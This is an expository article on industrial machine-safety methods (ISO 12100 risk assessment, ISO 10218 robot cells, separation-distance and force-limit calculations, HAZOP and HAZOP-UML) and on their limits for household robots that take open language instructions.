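# Industrial hazard analysis methods and their limits for household robots that take open instructions

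## Hazards, risk and the idea of intended use

Hazard analysis is the branch of safety engineering that works out, before a machine goes into use, how it could injure someone and how to prevent it. Engineers who install an industrial robot know what it will lift, where it will stand and who is likely to walk past, so they can address the dangers one at a time. The maker of a household robot that takes instructions in ordinary language knows much less, because the owner may ask for any task they can describe, in a home the maker has never seen.

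Most of the field's vocabulary comes from ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), published by the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies. It sets out the general concepts and method. Other standards cover single topics, such as guards or surface temperatures, or particular kinds of machine. The standards for particular machines take precedence where they deviate from the general ones. Industrial robots have their own, ISO 10218. Even so, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) report in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* that industry usually follows ISO 12100 when it analyses hazards, and that analysts rely on experience, expert knowledge and checklists.

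The procedure is also a legal requirement in the European Union. Annex I of the 2006 Machinery Directive, *Essential health and safety requirements*, obliges manufacturers to ensure that it is carried out. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* replaces the directive from January 2027.

### From a hot surface to a burn

ISO defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. In a machine that seals plastic bags by pressing them with a heated bar, the bar is a hazard for as long as it is hot, whether or not anyone is in the room. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes a person to at least one hazard, such as when the operator reaches into the machine to free a jammed bag. ISO defines a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm. In this example, the event is the operator's fingers touching the bar, and the harm is the resulting burn.

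Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, apply these terms to robots that take commands through language models. They treat exposure as the conditions of space, time and cause that together put a person within the hazard's sphere of influence. Much of prevention consists of limiting exposure. A bar that seals bags has to be hot to work, so the designer can't remove the hazard and must instead keep people away from the bar while it is hot.

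ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. A scratch that happens every week may matter less than an amputation that happens once in the life of a machine. ISO also tells designers to assume that any hazard will eventually lead to harm if they do nothing about it, so a long period without accidents does not justify leaving a hazard unguarded.

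ISO 12100 does not cover damage to domestic animals, property or the environment, an omission that matters more in a home than in a factory. Under its definition of harm, a robot that scalds a cat or ruins a carpet has done no harm unless a person is also hurt.

### The risk assessment loop

ISO requires the designer to take five actions, in this order:

1. Determine the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse.
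2. Identify the hazards and the hazardous situations that go with them.
3. Estimate the risk for each one.
4. Evaluate the risks and decide whether they need reducing.
5. Remove the hazard, or reduce its risk through protective measures.

Actions 1 to 4 make up the risk assessment, and action 5 is risk reduction. The designer repeats all five actions as often as necessary, because a protective measure changes the machine and may introduce new hazards.

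"Limits" here is a technical term for the description of the machine, people, surroundings and materials for which the analysis holds. Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO 12100:2012* (2012), the Malaysian adoption of the same standard, lists what the limits include. Use limits cover the machine's operating modes, whether the setting is industrial or domestic, the users' age, strength and training, and who else may come near, including visiting children. Space limits cover the machine's range of movement and the room people need around it. Time limits cover how long the machine and its wearing parts last and how often they need service. The designer also records limits such as the properties of the material, the level of cleanliness required and the temperatures the machine can stand. For the sealing machine, the limits might specify polythene bags up to a given thickness, two trained operators per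 shift, a clear metre on every side and a new bar once a year.

Hazard identification depends on that description. Under clause 5.4, the designer has to establish which operations the machine will perform and which tasks people will perform around it, with what materials and in what environment. ISO supplies a list of tasks, from setting up and feeding the machine to cleaning it and clearing a blockage. The burn in the example falls under clearing a blockage, so a designer who considered only normal running, with the operator's hands on the feed tray, would have missed it. The designer also has to consider malfunctions, whether from a software error or a damaged floor, and events unrelated to any task, such as lightning.

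In risk estimation, the designer judges how severe and how probable the harm from each hazardous situation would be. The probability depends on how often and for how long people are near the hazard, how likely a hazardous event is, and whether a person could still avoid or limit the harm. The European Union uses similar criteria to decide which categories of machinery need special conformity checks, and it also considers how many people the harm could affect and how reversible an injury would be.

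Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022) lists the considerations in ISO 12100 for the possibility of avoiding harm: whether the person is skilled or unskilled, whether the harm comes suddenly, quickly or slowly, and whether the person is aware of the risk. Risk also depends on use. In the article's example, the same chain saw poses different risks to a tree surgeon and to someone who carves sculptures with it.

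Few of these judgements are expressed in numbers. ISO acknowledges that in many applications the data will support only a qualitative estimate, and it warns against treating a small number of recorded accidents as a sign of low risk. Risk evaluation then means deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough. The law sets the minimum requirement, and the current state of the art provides a further standard for comparison.

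Analysts can overlook a good deal even when the limits are complete. Huck and colleagues simulated six typical robot workplaces, put one deliberate safety flaw into each, and used a virtual human to search for it. The figure had 36 combinations of walking and upper-body movement, and each attempt consisted of eight actions, which allows about 2.8 trillion sequences. A search algorithm rewarded for dangerous behaviour missed the flaw in one run out of sixty, while random movement missed it in seven. These were planted flaws in small scenes, so the miss rates are weak evidence about real factories, but they show that even small scenes allow a very large number of sequences. The search was feasible only because the researchers had a model of the robot, its barriers and its sensors, and a fixed criterion for an unsafe collision.

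### The order of risk reduction

When a risk is too high, the designer must follow ISO's fixed order for three kinds of measure rather than pick the cheapest remedy.

Inherently safe design comes first. It removes the hazard or lowers the risk by changing the machine, for instance with a bar that seals at a lower temperature or a feed that seldom jams. Safeguards come next, for hazards that the designer cannot reasonably remove. They include physical guards and devices that detect a person and stop the machine. An ordinary interlocked guard gives a stop command when someone opens it, but the stopped bar is still hot, so the sealing machine needs a guard that locks and stays shut until the danger has passed. Information for use, meaning warning signs, signals and the handbook, comes last. IDEC, a component manufacturer, stresses in its guide to the procedure that a maker may not rely on warnings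 and training alone.

After each step, the designer checks whether the measure has reduced the risk as intended and whether it has created new hazards. In ISO's flow chart, the designer also considers whether the machine's limits can be specified again. For example, a designer who cannot make the sealing machine safe for the general public can restrict it to trained operators and repeat the analysis with those narrower limits.

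Some risk always remains, and it passes to the user. In a factory, the user is an employer who can train staff, hand out gloves and require a permit before anyone opens the machine. ISO also leaves it to the user to add any protection that a process outside the intended use may require. A family has no safety department and is poorly placed to do either job, and unforeseen processes may be routine in a home with a general-purpose robot.

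### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

Intended use is the use of a machine in accordance with its instructions, so the manufacturer defines it by writing them. If a hazard analysis considered only intended use, a manufacturer could exclude dangers from the analysis by adding an instruction such as "keep hands outside the machine at all times".

Designers also have to account for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which ISO defines as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Its examples include carelessness, reflexes when something goes wrong, pressure to keep the machine running, the temptation to do a job the easiest way, and the behaviour of children. An operator who wedges open the guard on a sealing machine to clear jams faster is misusing it in this sense.

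The duty has limits. The 2024 first draft of a second edition of the standard, which appears with its successor in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), placed misuse that is illegal or not readily predictable outside the scope of a risk assessment, except for attacks on the machine's software.

Both concepts presuppose a task. An operator can depart from the proper way of sealing a bag only if there is one, and the designer can predict shortcuts only by knowing what the operator is trying to do. ISO and the European Union make the same assumption when they define a machine as an assembly of parts joined together "for a specific application". The European regulation also covers machines that still lack their software, provided that the software is meant for the specific application the manufacturer foresaw.

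### "Bring the hot coffee to my daughter"

Obi and colleagues give this sentence as an example of a command to a robot. It is an open instruction, meaning a request in ordinary language whose content the robot's designers did not fix in advance. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, relates the sentence to the scene and to what the robot can do, and produces a plan, such as finding the cup, gripping it and driving to the right room. In many systems the model writes the plan as code, which other software turns into movement. According to Obi and colleagues, most such planners will produce a plan for any command without checking whether it is hazardous.

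The instruction leaves out nearly everything a risk assessment needs. It does not specify the daughter's age, which room she is in, or whether the cup has a lid. The route from the kitchen to her may be clear, or there may be a dog, a loose rug and a box of toy bricks in the way.

Suppose the daughter is sixteen and sitting at her desk, and the coffee is in a closed travel mug. The hazard is hot liquid, the exposure lasts a few seconds at the handover, and she knows what coffee is and can pull her hand back. Now suppose she is two and sitting on the floor, and the cup is open. The instruction and the temperature of the coffee are the same, but a spill from above may land on her face and chest without warning, and she doesn't know to move away. Severity, exposure and the possibility of avoidance are all worse, and the robot's maker could not have known which girl the owner would mean.

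Makers of household goods have always had to design for users they do not know. ISO allows designers who lack facts about individual users to work from general information about the intended user population. This solves part of the problem for robot makers, who can assume, for example, that there will be toddlers. But a kettle only boils water, so its designer can consider the whole population of users with one operation in mind. The designer of a robot that takes open instructions does not know which operations it will perform. A broad statement of intended use, such as "fetching and carrying in the home", meets the formal requirement, but the person identifying hazards cannot tell from it whether the load is a pillow or a pan of oil.

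The revision of ISO 12100 does not yet offer a solution for robots that take open instructions. IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, an account by a firm that sells risk assessment software, reports that two drafts were voted down and a third went out for public comment on 1 August 2026. The new text adds artificial intelligence to the aspects a designer must consider under use limits, and adds unintended self-developing behaviour to the possible states of a machine. For details of such behaviour, IBF refers readers to a technical report on machine learning in machines "intended to operate within certain limits". That helps with machines that may learn to act outside their described limits, but a robot that takes open instructions has no such description of its tasks to begin with.

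Every later step in the loop depends on the limits set in the first. The designer identifies hazards within those limits, estimates risks for the people they cover, and chooses safeguards to suit the movements they allow. If nobody can set the limits, it is unclear how much of the loop can still be carried out.

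## Fenced cells and collaborative robots under ISO 10218

A factory can usually set those limits because an industrial robot is installed for a particular job. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, divides the work of making the robot safe between the company that builds the arm and the company that puts it to use.

In Part 1, which is for manufacturers, ISO (2025) treats the robot as "an incomplete machine". A robot arm ships with joints, motors and a controller, but no gripper, no program and nothing to carry. The manufacturer can measure how fast the arm moves and how quickly it stops, but can't know whether it will weld car doors or stack boxes, so ISO leaves the hazards of processes such as welding and laser cutting to Part 2.

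Part 2 of the standard (ISO, 2025) covers the finished machine, called a robot application. This consists of the robot, its end-effector (the gripper, torch or other tool at the end of the arm), the workpieces, the task program and any supporting equipment. The company that designs and assembles all this is called the integrator, and is often a specialist contractor. Many factories buy an arm and set it up themselves. According to Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, Part 2 applies to them too, though they may not realize it. She led the working group behind the current edition and works for the robot maker Universal Robots.

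ISO gives integrators no complete list of hazards, because the sources of hazards are "frequently unique to each robot application". A robot carrying a hot metal bolt may be more dangerous than one carrying a much larger box of paper tissues. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, says in its *Technical Manual* that two identical robots in one plant should each have their own risk assessment, since they may handle different parts, and one may stand next to a wall while the other stands next to a walkway. The manual follows the American version of the 2011 edition of ISO 10218.

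### A palletising cell, from task list to sign-off

Suppose a food company wants a robot to lift sealed cartons off a conveyor and stack them on pallets. OSHA recommends that a team including experienced workers list the tasks people will do around the robot and the hazards of each. The list for this cell might begin as follows.

| Task | What could go wrong | Protective measure |
|---|---|---|
| Walking past during normal running | The arm hits someone, or the gripper drops a carton | A fence beyond the arm's reach, and a gripper that holds on if its air supply fails |
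| Taking away a full pallet | Someone walks in through the pallet opening | A light curtain across the opening |
| Picking up a fallen carton | The arm restarts while a worker is inside | A gate that stops the robot, with the reset button outside |
| Teaching a new stacking pattern | The arm moves in a direction the programmer did not expect | Reduced speed and a hand-held enabling device |
| Cleaning a sensor | The clean sensor signals that a carton has arrived, and the arm resumes work | Power switched off and locked off before anyone enters |

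The last row is similar to an accident that OSHA describes. A service worker wiped a reflector while the robot was in automatic mode, and the robot received the signal it had been waiting for and struck him. OSHA also cites studies from Sweden and Japan indicating that many robot accidents happen outside normal operation, during programming, testing and maintenance, though it gives no rates.

Next, the integrator decides where to put the fence. An arm can often reach further than its job requires, but mechanical stops or safety software can confine it to a smaller region, called the restricted space. The integrator then builds the fence around that region. The area inside the fence, called the safeguarded space, needs enough clearance that the arm can't crush a worker against a post, as happened in another of OSHA's cases.

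Pallets have to leave the cell, so one side needs an opening. A light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the robot when something breaks them, can protect it. The curtain has to stand far enough away for the robot to stop before a person reaches it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies the formula from ISO 13855, the standard on positioning such devices:

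S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance, K is the approach speed the standard assumes (1.6 m/s for walking, 2 m/s for a reaching hand), and T is the total time the system takes to stop. C allows for how far a hand or arm can pass through the beams before the curtain detects it. In millimetres, C equals 8 × (d − 14), where d is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. For a person walking towards the robot, if the system takes half a second to stop and d is 30 mm, the curtain must be at least 800 + 128 = 928 mm from the danger.

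Opening the interlocked gate stops the robot, but closing the gate must not restart it, because a colleague might shut the gate while someone is still inside. A worker therefore checks that the cell is empty, then presses a separate reset button outside.

Programmers sometimes have to stand inside the cell while the arm moves. They switch the robot to manual mode, which limits its speed to 250 mm per second, and hold a three-position enabling device. The arm moves only while they hold the device in its middle position, so it stops if they let go or squeeze harder in alarm.

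### How reliable the gate switch has to be

Anyone who opens that gate relies on a switch, some wiring, a controller and the robot's brakes. Together they perform a safety function, which is to stop the robot when the gate opens. ISO 13849-1, the general standard for such control systems, grades safety functions in five performance levels, from *a* to *e*, by the probability of a dangerous failure per hour of use. At level *d* that probability is below one in a million, or less than one failure in about 114 years of continuous running. A parallel standard uses safety integrity levels (SIL), and SIL 2 corresponds to level *d*.

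The integrator can find the required level by answering three questions about what would happen without the safety function. A blow from a palletising arm could kill or maim, so the injury is serious. Workers enter the cell only now and then, so exposure is low. The arm moves too fast to dodge, so they have little chance of avoiding harm. On the standard's risk graph, those answers lead to level *d*. If workers entered many times an hour, the required level would be *e*.

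A performance level measures how reliably a safety function works, not whether the integrator chose the right function. For example, an extremely reliable gate switch doesn't protect a worker outside the fence if the arm throws a carton over it.

Before the robot starts work, the integrator tests the completed cell on site and the employer verifies the results. They measure how long the robot takes to stop, check the safety distances against that time, and confirm the settings of every safety function. OSHA warns employers not to rely on the integrator's word or a quick visual inspection. The employer can later detect changes to the safety settings by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from those settings.

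Suppose the company now switches to cartons twice as heavy. The arm may take longer to stop, which would put the light curtain too close to it, and the gripper may lose its load in a fast turn. The robot, fence and workers are the same, but ISO counts the workpieces as part of the application, so the assessment is out of date. OSHA tells employers to review the assessment when anything changes, and notes that a robot's pattern of movement is predictable as long as the workpiece and environment stay constant.

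A fence is the safeguard that depends least on knowing the robot's exact task. If nothing can get over or through it, people outside are safe even when the robot's program is wrong. Fencing requires that the work can go on without people nearby, that someone controls who enters, and that the robot stays put. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* shows that a walking robot breaks the last condition, because it can approach the light curtain from the inside, and its stopping time depends on its balance and where it is in its stride. The project limited the robot's route and speed, but still claimed only a worst-case bound based on measured stopping times, not a certified distance. A household robot has a more basic problem, because much of the work its owner wants done is in the same space as the family.

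### What the 2025 edition changed

Nelson Shea says the main change is to make explicit what careful readers of the 2011 edition could already infer. The new Part 1 requires more than twenty safety functions, up from only a few. It also states safety factors for lifting, which the 2011 edition omitted, though she knows of no problem this caused.

The new edition also distinguishes the application from the cell. A cell is an application together with the safeguards that protect people from it. Nelson Shea stresses that these safeguards need not include a fence. Laser scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions may be enough.

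Small robots now have lighter requirements. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the two editions clause by clause. The 2011 edition generally required performance level *d* for every robot's safety functions. The new edition requires only level *b* for Class I robots, whose moving parts weigh no more than 10 kg and which exert at most 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 mm per second. All other robots are Class II and still need level *d*. The paper also describes the new duty to assess cyber threats. An intruder could weaken a safeguard over the network, for example by raising a robot's speed limit.

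The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 also incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on robots that share their space with workers. The method for calculating separation distances is now a binding annex to Part 2, while the limits on contact force and pressure are in an annex that is only guidance. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) adds that the edition incorporates two earlier reports, one on end-effectors and one on stations where people load parts by hand. In Europe, national bodies have until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting standards, according to BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025).

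The revision of ISO 10218 dropped the term "collaborative robot" because, according to ISO, only an application can be collaborative. Sellers use the term for light arms with rounded edges. But an arm on its own has no tool, workpiece or installation site, so nobody can establish whether it is safe to work beside.

### Working without a fence

OSHA suggests that, before removing a fence, employers ask whether the job needs a person and a robot in the same place. If it does, the integrator can use one or more of three methods.

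With hand-guided control, the worker steers the arm directly, for example to lift a heavy box onto a lorry. The robot carries the weight and moves only while the worker holds down a control. This depends on the worker knowing the job and being able to see where the load is going. It would suit some household lifting, but the owner would have to do the task with the robot, so it would not help an owner who wants the robot to fetch something from another room.

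Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot away from people while it moves. With power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but not hard enough to injure them. Integrators often combine the two so that the robot works fast in an empty area and slows to a safe contact speed when someone approaches.

A robot can also wait in a monitored standstill, holding its position with its motors powered, and resume by itself once sensors confirm that everyone has left. OSHA treats this method as a supplement to the others. The method depends on sensors that keep detecting a person who stands still or bends down behind a table.

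### Calculating the separation distance

In a typical installation, a laser scanner near the floor monitors two zones. The robot slows when someone enters the outer zone and stops when they reach the inner one. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which the robot's speed falls linearly between the two boundaries. If the outer boundary is 2.1 m from the robot and the inner one 1.1 m, the robot would slow to half speed when a person is 1.6 m away.

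The inner boundary has to be far enough out that the robot comes to rest before the person reaches it. The required distance, as *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets it out, is a sum:

Separation distance = human travel + robot travel during reaction + robot stopping distance + intrusion allowance + position uncertainties

The person keeps walking while the system reacts and the robot brakes. The robot continues at full speed during the reaction time and then slows down. The intrusion allowance covers how far a hand can enter the field before the sensor detects it, and the uncertainties cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

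For example, a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that is moving towards them at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds to stop at constant deceleration. The integrator adds 0.2 m for intrusion and uncertainty.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human travel | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot travel during reaction | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
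| Robot stopping distance | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion and uncertainties | fixed allowance | 0.20 m |
| **Total** | | **1.09 m** |

The factor of a half appears because a robot that brakes at a constant rate from 1 m/s to zero averages 0.5 m/s. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also models the stop as constant speed followed by uniform deceleration. It includes the error from jerky human movement in the fixed allowance.

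More than half of the total comes from the person's movement. Slowing the robot still helps, mainly because it stops sooner and the person has less time to walk. At 0.5 m/s with the same braking, the robot would stop in 0.15 seconds and need about 0.69 m.

The calculated separation distance is only as reliable as its assumptions about people and equipment. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes a maximum human speed of 0.8 m/s because its workspace is small. That is half the walking speed in ISO 13855, and it halves the largest term in the calculation, the distance a person covers before the robot stops. That assumption may be reasonable for someone reaching across a bench, but it would be too low for someone walking up to it.

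The required distance also grows as equipment deteriorates. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through a case in which the system reacts 60 milliseconds later, the brakes weaken and the sensor readings become less certain. The distance increases by 0.96 m, to about 2.86 m, and weaker braking accounts for 0.70 m of the increase. A person 2 m from the robot would have been just far enough away before these changes but is now 0.86 m too close. Periodic stopping tests can detect such a change in a factory, but few households would know to run them.

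Even at the favourable figure of 1.09 m, a robot that kept its distance in a narrow home kitchen would stand idle for as long as anyone was cooking. The calculation also covers only collisions with a moving robot. If the robot from the earlier example stops while holding an open cup of hot coffee, it has met the requirement, but a two-year-old can still pull the cup down. In a factory cell, the integrator would have known about the hot liquid and could have required a lid.

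### Force and pressure limits, and the knife

Power and force limiting assumes that the robot and person will touch. The integrator lists the possible contacts and the part of the body each would hit, then compares the force and pressure of each contact with the limits ISO/TS 15066 sets for that body part. OSHA's guidance is to prevent any contact with sensitive areas such as the face, temples and throat.

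The limits also depend on whether the person can move away. Contact is transient if the arm bumps a shoulder that is free to recoil, and quasi-static if it pins a hand against a table. The integrator therefore needs to know the location of any surface, such as a table, that the arm could pin someone against.

The force limit leads to a limit on speed. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) derives it from the energy that the impact transfers, given the greatest permissible force F on a body region, that region's stiffness k, and the effective masses of the robot and the body part. If the body region behaves like a spring, it has absorbed F²/2k of energy when the force reaches the limit. Setting this equal to the kinetic energy of the impact gives

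v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m(robot) + 1/m(body)

Here μ combines the two masses into one. For illustration only, a force limit of 150 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, an effective robot mass of 10 kg and a body mass of 40 kg give a μ of 8 kg and a maximum permissible speed of about 0.34 m/s. A heavier load raises the robot's effective mass and lowers the permissible speed, so the integrator needs to know what the robot will carry to complete the calculation.

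An integrator uses the formula and also measures the force and pressure of each expected contact, which OSHA recommends doing before the factory accepts the robot. If a measurement is too high, the integrator can reduce the speed, pad a corner or fit a rounder gripper.

Suppose a padded arm has passed all these tests, and someone then gives it a kitchen knife. It still moves at the same speed, and its sensors still stop it at the same force, say 100 newtons. Spread over 10 cm² of padding, that force produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre. Along 5 cm of blade touching the skin over a width of 0.1 mm, it produces 2,000 newtons per square centimetre, which is 200 times as high.

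Reducing the force to compensate would leave half a newton, roughly the weight of an egg, which is too little to slice a loaf. Even that force might injure someone, because the contact limits are meant to prevent pain from pressing and bumping, and a sliding blade can cut with very little pressure. The joint sensors in many of these robots don't solve the problem either, because they measure how hard the arm pushes, which can be the same for a knife as for a wooden spoon.

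The contact limits apply to the whole application, including the end-effector and the workpiece. OSHA notes that even a robot able to lift only 3 kg can be part of a very dangerous application. A factory that needs a robot to cut things can cover the blade, keep people at a distance while it is exposed, or put the fence back. Each solution requires the integrator to know about the blade in advance, but a household robot may pick up a knife because its owner asked for sliced tomatoes.

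### No integrator at home

Both parts of ISO 10218 exclude "consumer products, as this is household use to which the public can have access", and so exclude household robots. The standard covers workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, where the people inside are working adults. Part 2 also excludes hazards from the movement of a robot's base and from inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metal or acid. A wheeled robot carrying a pan of hot oil through a flat would arguably fall outside Part 2 on all three grounds.

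The exclusion exists because the safeguards rely on trained workers and on a supervisor who can discipline someone who defeats the gate switch. Contact limits chosen for working adults may also be unsafe for a toddler or a frail grandparent. A robot maker can still borrow the technology, and a household arm with low force, soft covers and reliable stopping functions will be safer than one without them. But the maker cannot use compliance with ISO 10218 as evidence that the home is safe.

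In a home, the integrator is harder to replace than any of the equipment. Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee, and Part 2 covers misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee. The integrator can foresee misuse in much more detail because they have seen the building, met the workers and read the program. A household robot's manufacturer doesn't know the rooms, and its owner doesn't know how to calculate a stopping distance. A professional installer could learn about both the robot and the rooms, but would still not know what the family will ask the robot to do later.

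## HAZOP: hazards as deviations from a stated intention

The team that assessed the palletising cell listed the tasks around the robot and then relied on experience to work out what could go wrong with each. A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is more systematic. The team first writes down what each part of a system is supposed to do. For each part, they then go through a list of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", and consider whether the part could deviate from its purpose in the way each word suggests and what would happen if it did.

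Engineers have applied HAZOP to robots that work in physical contact with people. But HAZOP always starts from a written purpose, and a household robot that takes open instructions receives its purpose one request at a time.

### From chemical plants to an international standard

HAZOP began in 1964 at the British chemical company ICI, where engineers were designing a plant to make phenol, according to Crawley (2018) in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*. Chemical plants were growing quickly in the 1960s, and some of the new ones worked badly. One took about three years to reach full capacity, and the company abandoned another within six months of starting it up. ICI's engineers adapted Method Study, a technique for examining a job step by step, and tested the finished procedure on a boiler plant in 1968. The first publication came in 1974, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *HAZOP*,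 and an industry guide followed in 1977.

ICI's engineers developed HAZOP with large continuous plants in mind, running in steady state, where the same liquid flows through the same pipe for months. Batch plants, which follow a recipe, need different treatment because each step has its own parameters and guide words. Crawley writes that study leaders in the 1980s tended to treat the two alike and so could miss some outcomes. Most household tasks are more like batch processes than continuous ones.

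The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical technology, published a standard for HAZOP in 2001 and revised it in 2016. The second edition, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), describes the method as a "deliberate search for deviations from the design intent". The design intent is the range of behaviour that the designer wants or specifies, and a guide word defines one type of departure from it. The first edition, IEC (2001), gives these guide words:

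| Guide word | Type of deviation |
|---|---|
| No | Nothing that the designer intended happens |
| More, less | A quantity is too high or too low |
| As well as | Something extra happens alongside the intended result |
| Part of | Only some of the intention comes about |
| Reverse | The logical opposite happens |
| Other than | Something quite different happens instead |
| Early, late | The timing is wrong by the clock |
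| Before, after | The order of events is wrong |

### "Reverse" in a pipe and in a robot's gripper

A HAZOP team might study a pump that sends acid from a storage tank through a pipe into a reactor. The IEC recommends a team of at least four people and rarely more than seven. The leader should not be closely involved in the project. The team also needs the designer, who can explain how the system would respond to a fault, and someone who represents the users.

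The team divides the plant into parts small enough to describe properly, and this pipe is one of them. IEC suggests describing a part by its material, activity, source and destination, which here are the acid, the transfer, the tank and the reactor. The leader picks one of these elements, or a measurable characteristic of it such as the rate of flow, and applies the guide words in turn. For "reverse", the record might look like this:

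1. **Element:** the flow of acid from the tank to the reactor.
2. **Guide word:** reverse.
3. **Deviation:** the contents of the reactor flow back into the tank.
4. **Causes:** the pump stops while the pressure is higher in the reactor than in the tank.
5. **Consequences:** the chemicals react in the tank, which has no cooling, and the tank bursts.
6. **Safeguards:** a valve that lets liquid through in only one direction, and a temperature alarm on the tank.

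An engineer who thinks of the pipe as a way of getting acid into the reactor may never picture liquid flowing the other way. The guide word prompts the engineer to picture it. The team records the problem even if the one-way valve is already in the design, because valves can stick. It then works through the remaining guide words before moving on to the next element. The team skips combinations that make no sense, such as a reversed temperature.

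Another common technique, failure mode and effects analysis, starts with a faulty component and works forward to its effects on the system. A HAZOP team starts with a deviation and works backward to its causes and forward to its consequences. The team can therefore find problems that involve no broken part, such as an operator opening two valves in the wrong order.

IEC notes that "reverse" normally has no use in studies of programmable electronics, where the elements are signals and data, but it is useful for robots, which move things and work with people. When a robot hands a metal part to a worker, the worker should grip the part before the robot lets go. If the order is reversed, the part lands on the worker's foot. One possible cause is a sensor that registers a knock as a grip, and one possible safeguard is to open the gripper only after a steady pull.

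### Helping a patient to stand up

A pipe has a flow, a pressure and a temperature, but helping someone out of a chair has no standard list of elements. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, takes the elements from the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a set of diagrams that engineers draw early in a project to describe what a system should do. He uses three kinds of diagram. A use case describes a service the robot provides and the conditions that must hold. A sequence diagram shows the messages between person and robot, including pushes and pulls. A state machine shows the robot's operating modes and what makes it switch between them.

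His main example is MIRAS, a motorised walking aid for people in elderly care centres who can't manage with an ordinary wheeled walker. It has a mobile base and a moving handlebar, helps patients to stand up, walk and sit down, and monitors their health. The use case for standing up has nine conditions:

- **Before the operation:** the patient is sitting down, the robot is waiting to start, the robot is in front of the patient, and the battery has enough charge for this task and for helping the patient to sit down again.
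- **Throughout:** the patient holds both handles, the robot is in standing-up mode, and the patient's physiological readings are acceptable.
- **Afterwards:** the patient is standing, and the robot is in a mode that lets the patient steer it by pushing.

Guiochet reinterprets six guide words to fit conditions like these. "No" means the robot doesn't check the condition, and "other than" means it checks and gets the wrong answer. "As well as" means the check is correct but another, unexpected condition is also true. "Part of" means the robot checks only some of what it should. "Early" and "late" mean it checks too early or too late. Nine conditions and six guide words give 54 possible deviations for this one use case. For example, if the robot never checks that it is in front of the patient, the patient may try to stand while the robot is badly placed, strain to reach it and fall.

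The analysts worked through the battery condition as follows:

| | "No" | "Other than" |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | The charge is too low, but the robot starts the operation | The charge is sufficient, but the robot's estimate is too low |
| Effect on the task | The robot stops partway through standing or walking | The robot refuses to start |
| Effect on the patient | Loss of balance or a fall | Confusion |
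| Possible causes | A hardware or software failure, or an error in the specification | The same |
| Recommendation | Work out the worst-case power consumption in advance, and rely on the lower bound of the charge estimate | None |

They noted that if the robot stopped mid-lift, the patient would most probably drop back onto the seat. They still listed the row under hazard 6, a fall caused by the robot, which they rated severe, and recommended displaying the remaining battery time.

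The battery condition requires enough charge to help the patient sit down again, so whoever wrote it had already considered that the battery might run out while the patient was standing and holding on to the robot. The guide word led the analysts to ask how this precaution might fail.

### Trials on three robots

Guiochet's laboratory in Toulouse tried the method on MIRAS and on two factory robots. PHRIENDS was a mobile robot with a lightweight arm that could hand objects to workers. SAPHARI, also a mobile robot with an arm, carried boxes of parts between workstations in an area that workers could enter freely.

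The laboratory recruited one analyst for each project and trained them in the method. The analyst drew the diagrams and checked them with specialists, including hospital doctors for MIRAS, then worked through the deviations alone. Another member of the laboratory revised the results, and the specialists reviewed the final lists of hazards and recommendations. In an ordinary HAZOP, by contrast, the specialists sit in on every session. Guiochet argues that one analyst is enough because the diagrams already contain much of the specialists' knowledge.

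| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use cases | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| Conditions | 39 | 45 | 54 |
| Use-case deviations analysed | 297 | 317 | 324 |
| Of these, interpreted | 179 | 134 | 65 |
| Messages | 91 | 52 | 122 |
| Message deviations analysed | 1,397 | 676 | 2,196 |
| Of these, interpreted | 589 | 163 | 87 |
| Hazards found | 21 | 16 | 28 |

An interpreted deviation is one that the analyst could give a meaning to. For MIRAS, the analyst considered 993 deviations in use cases and messages and interpreted 297 of them. These led to only 16 hazards because many deviations lead to the same harm. A fall caused by the robot appeared 51 times in the use-case analysis alone. Each of the three studies took less than half a person-month, so the large number of combinations did not make the method impractical.

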